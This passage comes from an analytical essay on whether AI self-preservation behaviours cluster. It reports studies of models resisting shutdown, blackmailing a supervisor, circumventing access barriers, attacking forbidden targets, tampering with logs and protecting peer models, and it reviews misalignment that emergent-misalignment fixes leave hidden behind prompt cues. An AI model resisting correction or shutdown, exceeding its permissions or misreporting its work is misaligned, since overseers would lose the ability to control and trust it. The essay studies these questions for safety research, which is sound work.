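A disturbance can seem to remove a cluster when it has only changed the circumstances in which the cluster appears. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found this with three methods of preventing or reversing emergent misalignment. The models gave few or no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but still gave them when a prompt resembled the training data.

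One method was to fine-tune GPT-4o on various mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles a coding task, the rate rose to 25.0 per cent. With only 20 per cent insecure code, the rate in this format was still 22.3 per cent.

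The cue does not have to involve code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but none to a user who was bored on a road trip.

Training on harmless conversations afterwards worked better. After 10,000 such examples, the coding prompt produced misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time. That was about ten times the rate without that prompt, but far below the original level.

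The remaining method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the unwanted behaviour seem expected, in the hope that the model will not adopt it more generally. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. In nine of ten training runs, this largely stopped the model from calling itself Hitler when the prompt had no such instruction. Models trained without the instruction did so 31 per cent of the time. But putting the instruction back in the prompt brought the rate close to 100 per cent, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" produced a substantial rate. Results varied greatly between training runs, so a disturbance test needs several runs of each kind.

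The cue brought back more than the behaviour in the training data. Models trained on a mixture that included insecure code gave bad answers on many other subjects when they saw a coding cue. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's general tendencies and teaches it others tied to particular contexts, and that the three methods mainly reduce the general ones. Their experiments were small and did not include reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how often this happens in commercial training.

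The same thing could mislead someone testing the server agent. Suppose that after she trains away its objections, the four rates fall to 4, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, but are 38, 40, 39 and 40 per cent when the prompt resembles the agent's original training tasks. She has removed almost nothing, but if she saw only the first set of rates, she might conclude that she had suppressed a common cause.

She should therefore test each altered model with ordinary prompts, prompts that resemble the data that first produced the behaviours, and prompts that resemble the data used to remove them. She should also give the unaltered model the same prompts, to check whether a cue produces the behaviours by itself. An online essay, *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, warns that researchers can misread how far a trait generalises if they don't control for differences between training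 and test prompts. But nobody can try every possible cue, and outside researchers rarely know what a commercial model was trained on. High rates of the behaviours after a disturbance are therefore stronger evidence that the cluster remains than low rates are that it has gone.

### Forecasting a behaviour nobody has measured

Even a cluster that survives every disturbance in one model might not help researchers predict anything about another model. If self-preservation is a projectable category, they should be able to predict an unmeasured behaviour in a model family they have not studied.

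To test whether the cluster predicts new cases, researchers would first use several known model families to estimate how hiding mistakes relates to objecting, copying and resisting. They would then measure those three behaviours in a new family and publish a forecast for hiding before anyone measured it. They would also publish a rival forecast based only on the new models' general capability and their developer's record on hiding. If the developer had no earlier models, the rival forecast would use capability alone.

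The record of a developer's other models can be a strong predictor of a model's conduct. Petrova and Burden gave each of their 24 models an overall score for good conduct, and 21 of these models had at least one other model from the same company in the sample. We can use the published scores to test two simple guesses for these 21. Guessing that each model would match the average of the others is off by an average of 0.43 points on a 1-to-5 scale, while guessing that it would match its own company's other models is off by only 0.22. A forecast based on self-preserving behaviours must be more accurate than guesses like this to show that the category adds anything.

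Suppose capability and developer lead to a forecast that the new models will hide 30 per cent of their mistakes. The models often object, copy themselves and resist retraining, so adding those behaviours raises the forecast to 50 per cent. If the true figure is 46 per cent, the errors are 16 and 4 points. One success could be luck, so the researchers would repeat the test with many families and compare the average squared errors:

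improvement = 1 − (error with the behaviours)/(error without them)

If the average squared errors were 100 and 160, the improvement would be 1 − 100/160 = 0.375. A value of zero would mean the other behaviours added nothing, and a negative value would mean they made the forecasts worse. The rival forecast should also include the models' record of lying about other matters, to control for a general habit of deception.

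Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, carried out part of such a test. They fine-tuned five models from four families to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and then measured unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. They found that the two rates were related by roughly the same equation across models:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

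Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The slope β shows how strongly the rate on one subject follows the rate on the other. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84 per cent of the time would have a position of about 0.1 for home repairs, meaning it would give unsafe advice on them about 54 per cent of the time.

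The researchers then estimated the equation from three families and used it to predict results in the fourth. They scored the predictions so that 1 meant perfect and 0 meant no better than always predicting the fourth family's average. The median score was 0.65 for unsafe advice and 0.92 for sycophancy. Six of the 40 scores for unsafe advice were negative, meaning those forecasts were worse than predicting the average.

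These are good results for a family left out of the estimate, but the test was easier than a test of self-preservation would be. Mukherjee and colleagues predicted the same trait on a new subject, and they had deliberately trained that trait into every model. A test of self-preservation would have to predict a different behaviour, such as using a model's objections to predict whether it hides.

The relationship depended partly on how the researchers fine-tuned the models. Language models process text in a series of layers, and the researchers sometimes trained only three of them. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Settings such as the learning rate mostly changed how much unsafe advice a model gave on both subjects, without changing the slope. An equation estimated from models trained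 one way may therefore fail for models trained another way, even in the same family.

Hunter and colleagues used results from other models to forecast how fine-tuning a model to raise one trait would affect its other traits, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, which read the tests but not the results, reached about 0.35. A stronger baseline, the average shift in each trait across the other fine-tuning runs on the same model, reached 0.58 without using information about which trait was being raised. Knowing which trait was raised therefore seems to have helped, but less than the 0.71 alone would suggest. Two of the three models were versions of Qwen3.5-9B, so this was only partly a test on unfamiliar models.

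### A category that predicts within one family only

Forecasts might succeed in one model family and fail in all others. For example, objecting might predict hiding in every model from company A but in none from company B. Mukherjee and colleagues found a milder difference of this kind when they trained models to give dangerous advice on extreme sports. The slope linking such advice to unsafe medical advice was 0.16 in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 in the other models.

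The category might predict behaviour in company A's models without being a kind there, because successive versions of a model often share much of their training, and sometimes their original weights. If version 5 hides mistakes simply because version 4 did, researchers could forecast this without measuring any other behaviour. They should therefore check whether measuring objecting improves the forecast after they account for the previous version's rate of hiding mistakes. If it doesn't, the forecasts show only that the versions resemble one another, and give no reason to call the category a kind.

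If objecting does improve the forecast, self-preservation could be one kind with a limited range. Zoologists keep the category of mallards even when what they learn about mallards doesn't hold for geese. A company that runs only A's models could rely on the category, but a regulator who had to assess every company's models could not.

There might be several kinds if B's models had a different cluster, for example if their objecting predicted copying but not hiding. Separate names would then be better for forecasting, because a shared name would lead people to expect hiding when they saw B's models object.

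An experiment could help decide between these possibilities. Suppose researchers suspect that A's models have the cluster because A rewards them for finishing long tasks. They could train a copy of one of B's models with the same rewards. If objecting then began to predict hiding in that copy, the category would apply to models with that training, whichever company made them. If it did not, the cluster might depend on something else in A's training, and researchers would not yet have reason to expect it in another company's models.

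## Applying the tests to self-preservation in current models

Most of the evidence on self-preservation in AI models concerns only one of the server agent's four behaviours, its response to shutdown. Researchers have run more than 100,000 shutdown tests since 2025, and the results depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. The three accounts disagree about whether models that resist shutdown also copy themselves, resist retraining or hide their mistakes, and there is far less evidence on that question.

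### The experiments of 2025

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), they ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models.

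*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports how often models resisted shutdown under different instructions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the user's message told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of trials after the researchers added that it should comply even if this interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

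*Existential Indifference* gives a higher maximum of 97 per cent, despite explicit instructions not to interfere. The two figures may come from different versions of the prompt, because Palisade also varied whether the instruction appeared in the user's message or the system prompt.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* proposes a simpler explanation than a survival drive. The model is told to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, but not which instruction takes priority. The researchers tested this in a similar environment, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem. Even a model that looked around briefly before accepting shutdown counted as non-compliant, whereas Palisade had counted only successful interference.

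| What the researchers told the model | Compliance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compliance, o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% | not given |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% | not given |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% | 100% |

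The last row is the strongest evidence here against a drive to stay in operation. The instructions did not give shutdown priority, and a model that valued staying in operation would have had about as much reason to resist after the last problem as before it. Gemini complied in all 1,000 trials, which implies a true rate of resistance below about 0.3 per cent in this setting.

The row about replacement is weaker evidence than it seems. Compliance was already 100 per cent before the researchers added the threat of replacement, so the threat could only have shown an effect by overriding the clearest instruction in the study. Adding it to the prompt with 84 per cent compliance would have been a more sensitive test. Thorstad treats the threat as a further clarification that ended the resistance, but the earlier instructions had already ended it.

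It is also unclear whether Gemini treated the shutdown as real. Its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33 per cent of the non-compliant episodes without a warning, and in 89 per cent of the smaller set with one. Google DeepMind concludes that the environment is too noisy to detect a mild preference for self-preservation, and doesn't rule one out.

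A commenter on the post objected that a model might recognise shutdown as an obstacle to its goals, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, and still give more weight to an explicit instruction. Clearer instructions would then suppress the behaviour without removing the reasoning behind it. A reply distinguished a narrow form of this reasoning, in which shutdown would stop the model from completing the task it has just received, from a general tendency towards self-preservation instilled by training. The narrow form seems enough to explain the results. This matters for the theory of drives because the narrow form gives a model no reason to resist shutdown once its task is over.

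Anthropic's study of "agentic misalignment", by Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025), involved more serious conduct. As Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and had a damaging secret, and it resorted to blackmail. Thorstad does not report how often this happened. The case shows that a model can resort to blackmail, but the case for a drive depends on how much rarer blackmail is when nobody plans a shutdown, and when the model has a harmless way to object.

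### Newer models at ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven more recent models on programming work. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of an agent partway through a job, then noted how the model responded. The jobs came from SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks on a computer's command line) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and coding agents). They used 50 jobs from each source, six versions of the request and ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models.

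The agent could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator. In a smaller set of 300 tests per model and benchmark, the researchers left out the check and the instructions that went with it. They also hid requests to stop in files and query results that the agent read during its work. An agent *should* ignore those, since anyone could have written them. Every column in the table except the last shows the percentage of requests that the model did not obey.

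| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without | SWE-chat, with check | Hidden requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 | 26 of 32 |
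| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 0 | 1 of 32 |

These rates are much lower than Palisade's, including for the newer models from OpenAI and xAI. Some of the difference may come from changes in training, but the tests also differ. Palisade's models could interfere with the shutdown, whereas these models could only obey, delay, refuse or keep working. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score.

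Disobedience after a successful signature check is rarer still. On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of the disobedient responses came after the check had confirmed the request, and these made up less than 1 per cent of all responses. Some disobedient responses are not resistance. In 18.5 per cent of those on SWE-chat, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

SWE-chat is probably the best guide to ordinary use. When two outside models estimated how likely each transcript was to be a test, SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79 on average, close to the 0.81 for real use, while both benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher. However, the tested models might recognise a test from different signs than the outside models do.

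### Reasons for not stopping

Another model sorted the disobedient responses by the reason the agent gave. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6 per cent called the request suspicious and 22.0 per cent put the task first. On SWE-chat, 25.8 per cent put the task first and 20.7 per cent called the request suspicious. On SWE-bench, about half gave no reason. No named category covers a wish to remain in operation, although the mixed category "other", at 8 to 17 per cent, could include some cases. Biyani and colleagues note that a stated reason doesn't establish what caused the response.

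Changes in the rates give some independent support to these explanations. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent near the beginning of the recordings to 1.2 per cent near the end, when more agents said they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, largely because fewer of its responses called the request suspicious. Carrying on after a request to stop therefore seems to have at least two causes, which are strongest at different points in a job.

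One of the six requests was only a notice that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's changes. It had the lowest rate of non-compliance in all three datasets. We would expect this of an agent that resists in order to finish its work, since cancellation removes the point of finishing. An agent that resists in order to survive would not have that reason to comply. But this request didn't mention terminating the agent, so an agent with a survival drive might not have recognised the threat.

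Doubt about who sent a request also seems to affect whether the model obeys it. Fable 5 disobeyed 23.0 per cent of the Terminal-Bench requests when it had no way to check them and none when it could check them. The instructions that came with the check also listed the agent's options and identified its operator, so clearer instructions could explain some of the improvement, as in the Google DeepMind study.

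If doubt about the source were the main cause, the models that disobeyed the most genuine requests would also ignore the most hidden ones. They tended to do so on Terminal-Bench without the check, where the published figures give a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two. With only seven models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so this is suggestive at best. Qwen fits the pattern most clearly, having disobeyed nearly half the genuine requests and all 32 hidden ones. A high rate of "shutdown resistance" in such a model may partly reflect caution that its operators would otherwise welcome.

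### Whether the four behaviours go together

None of these studies measured shutdown resistance, self-copying and resistance to goal change as separate behaviours in the same models. Petrova and Burden's comparison of 24 models comes closest, but it has a single score for self-preservation.

Broad definitions make the gap harder to see. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts a model as resisting shutdown if it pleads, delays, bargains, recruits the user to its cause or seeks backups and copies of itself. Suppose one model always pleads and never seeks copies, while another does the opposite. Both would count as resisting every time, and the label would not show that the two behaviours never occurred together. But a test that counted only explicit objections would miss most of the resistance. Without the signature check, 77 per cent of the disobedient responses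 that Biyani and colleagues recorded came from agents that kept working without refusing or asking for a delay.

Evidence from 2023 weakly suggests that objecting to shutdown and protecting one's goals have different causes. In questionnaires described in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), larger models expressed a stronger preference for preserving their goals, and a preference for avoiding shutdown increased with more reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements determine the reward. The models were only answering questions and are now several generations old, so we can infer little from their answers about what a current agent would do.

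The system cards that companies publish with new models add some evidence on other kinds of misconduct. The alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers obeying restrictions, deceiving users and unintended contact between agents, but has no shutdown test. It includes results for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the seven models in the table above. At maximum reasoning effort, the model tried to get round a barrier such as an access warning in 64 per cent of runs. In a set of extremely difficult hacking tasks, it attacked a forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs. In Biyani and colleagues' tests with the signature check, the same model disobeyed at most 0.3 per cent of requests to stop.

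The two groups used different tasks and settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can be very persistent when it meets obstacles and still stop when someone tells it to. If a general determination to finish the task produced all self-preserving behaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol should have resisted shutdown more often. But an explicit request to stop may suppress that determination in a way that an error message doesn't.

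GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both of OpenAI's tests, with rates of 19 and 0 per cent. Rates of several kinds of misconduct fell together from Sol to Astra, which fits the general dimension of good conduct found in earlier comparisons. These declines can't show whether self-preservation forms a cluster of its own. Low rates are also hard to interpret because Astra often mentions that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of its samples at high reasoning effort and in 50.6 per cent at the maximum.

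Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) claims that its models have no dangerous coherent misaligned goals and only limited misalignment that depends on context. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties". If these judgements are right, they count against a strong and general survival drive in Anthropic's models. But they are the developer's overall judgements, which don't establish whether a model that shows one mild self-preserving behaviour is more likely to show another.

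### What might connect the behaviours

Attachment to the task could connect at least two of the four. An agent that gives its task too much weight has a reason to ignore a request to stop and to conceal an error that might lead someone to intervene. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to seem to have completed them. METR knew of no cases outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power.

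A behavior listed as part of a drive can have another explanation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to tamper with logs. But according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR's August investigation found that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

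Doubt about who sent a message might connect another pair of behaviours, resistance to shutdown and resistance to goal change. An agent that distrusts an unsigned request to stop may also distrust an unsigned announcement that its goals are about to change. It would then seem to resist both, although a valid signature could remove the resistance in each case.

Human writing is another possible source of self-preservation. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to keep other models running. The researchers call this "peer preservation" and suggest that models may have learned it from human accounts of protecting loved ones or strangers. They also suggest a general aversion to harming other agents as an explanation. An internal state that represented only the model's own continued operation couldn't explain peer preservation, but an aversion to shutting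 down any AI system could explain both peer preservation and self-preservation. To test that, researchers would have to check whether the models that protect others are also the ones that resist their own shutdown.

*Existential Indifference* proposes that shutdown resistance and a model's bias in favour of keeping itself in use have a common cause, an underlying disposition in how the model writes about its own ending. It predicts that a model fine-tuned to be indifferent to its ending would show neither the resistance nor the bias. The hypothesis is easy to refute, because it would fail if such a model still resisted shutdown.

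That prediction refers to a bias measured by a benchmark from Migliarini and colleagues (2026). In the benchmark, a model decides whether to replace one piece of software with another, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. If it exaggerates the drawbacks of switching when it is the system in use but dismisses them when it is the replacement, this counts as a bias toward self-preservation. Swapping the roles controls for a general dislike of change, which few shutdown tests do. But the benchmark measures what a model argues, and a model that argues for keeping itself might still stop when asked.

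### Disturbance and prediction

Changing the instructions is the only disturbance researchers have tried extensively on shutdown resistance, and it often has a very large effect. In the Palisade experiments, one instruction reduced o3's resistance from at least 88 per cent to 2 per cent. The behaviour therefore depends on context, but we can't tell whether a cluster survived, because nobody in those experiments recorded what happened to copying or concealment when resistance fell.

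Fine-tuning can also create self-preserving talk that spreads beyond the training examples. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, researchers trained models on single answers to questions such as "Are you alive?". The answers explained why the model's continued operation mattered, for instance because shutdown would lose unfinished work. The models then argued for their own continued operation in longer test conversations. The comparison data also gave reasons, so the control was weaker than it could have been.

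Researchers could test for a cluster by re-scoring the existing conversations separately for arguing, refusing, deceiving and seeking copies. If training a model to argue for its survival also made it deceive people about its work, the two behaviours would be connected in some way. If the training only produced more arguing, that would favour the behavioural-list account.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* examines whether researchers can change a small model's choices between "keep" and "stop" without changing its answers on unrelated tasks. It also cautions that choosing "keep" doesn't demonstrate a self-preservation motive. To test for a cluster, the researchers would need to add choices about copying and goal change and check whether these shift with the shutdown choices.

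There is a little evidence that shutdown resistance is projectable from one kind of work to another. The published rates in Biyani and colleagues' study give a rank correlation of 0.81 between SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench when the agents could check signatures, but only 0.32 when they couldn't. Neither figure is precise, because they come from only seven models, with fewer tests run without the check. The type of request also matters. On SWE-chat, Qwen disobeyed 18.2 per cent of plain requests to stop, while Kimi disobeyed most often when the request cited an emergency elsewhere, at 7.4 per cent. More importantly, all these figures concern one behaviour, so they don't show that a model's response to shutdown predicts whether it will copy itself, resist retraining or hide its mistakes.

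### Verdict on the three accounts

The common-cause account has no direct support. The results count against a strong drive for continued operation in the tested models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all accepted shutdown after finishing their task, and newer models resisted least when someone cancelled their task. These results don't rule out a weaker drive, or a different common cause such as attachment to the task.

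An experiment in which shutdown *helped* the model complete its task would do most to change this verdict. Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can try to prevent its shutdown, try to cause it, or do neither. Under Thornley's assumptions, the agent reliably prevents shutdown if it prefers what would happen if it stayed on, and causes shutdown if it prefers what would happen after being shut down.

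With invented numbers, suppose the agent is 90 per cent likely to finish the job if it stays on, and that after a shutdown the job has a 50 per cent chance of completion. Shutdown has a probability of 0.5 if the agent does nothing, 0.1 if it tries to prevent it and 0.9 if it requests it. The job's overall chance of completion is then:

- prevent: 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 90 = 86 per cent
- do nothing: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 90 = 70 per cent
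- request: 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 90 = 54 per cent

An agent that cares only about the job will therefore try to prevent shutdown. Suppose instead that a better model will take over after the shutdown and is 95 per cent likely to finish the job. The three figures become 90.5, 92.5 and 94.5 per cent, so the same agent should request its own shutdown. An agent that also values staying in operation enough will still try to prevent shutdown. Researchers should run both versions without telling the agent which instruction has priority, and measure all four behaviours in each. If all four stayed common when shutdown helped the job, the case for an internal survival state would be much stronger, and researchers could look for that state and suppress it.

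For now, the behavioural-list account fits the evidence best. Shutdown resistance seems to have several ordinary causes, and other kinds of overreach are common in GPT-5.6 Sol even though it nearly always stops on request. But the account also requires that the four behaviours be unconnected, which is as untested as the rival claims.

To test whether the four behaviours cluster, researchers would have to score each one separately in the same models, along with an unrelated kind of deception. About 29 independent models would give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Models from the same company are not independent, so researchers should also compare prompts within each model. If the behaviours were correlated in both comparisons, even after controlling for deception in general, the list account would be hard to defend.

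There is no evidence yet for a cluster sustained by several mechanisms. Attachment to the task and doubt about a message's source are plausible mechanisms, but how they might link behaviours is still conjecture.

Biyani and colleagues' method could test this with little modification. Researchers would give one group of agents a way to verify messages, tell a second group that their task no longer matters, do both for a third group and do neither for a fourth. Within each group, they would compare agents that ignore requests to stop with agents that comply, and measure how much more often the former copy themselves, resist new goals and hide mistakes. If much of that difference remained after either change alone but almost none remained after both, it would be the first good evidence for the several-mechanism account.
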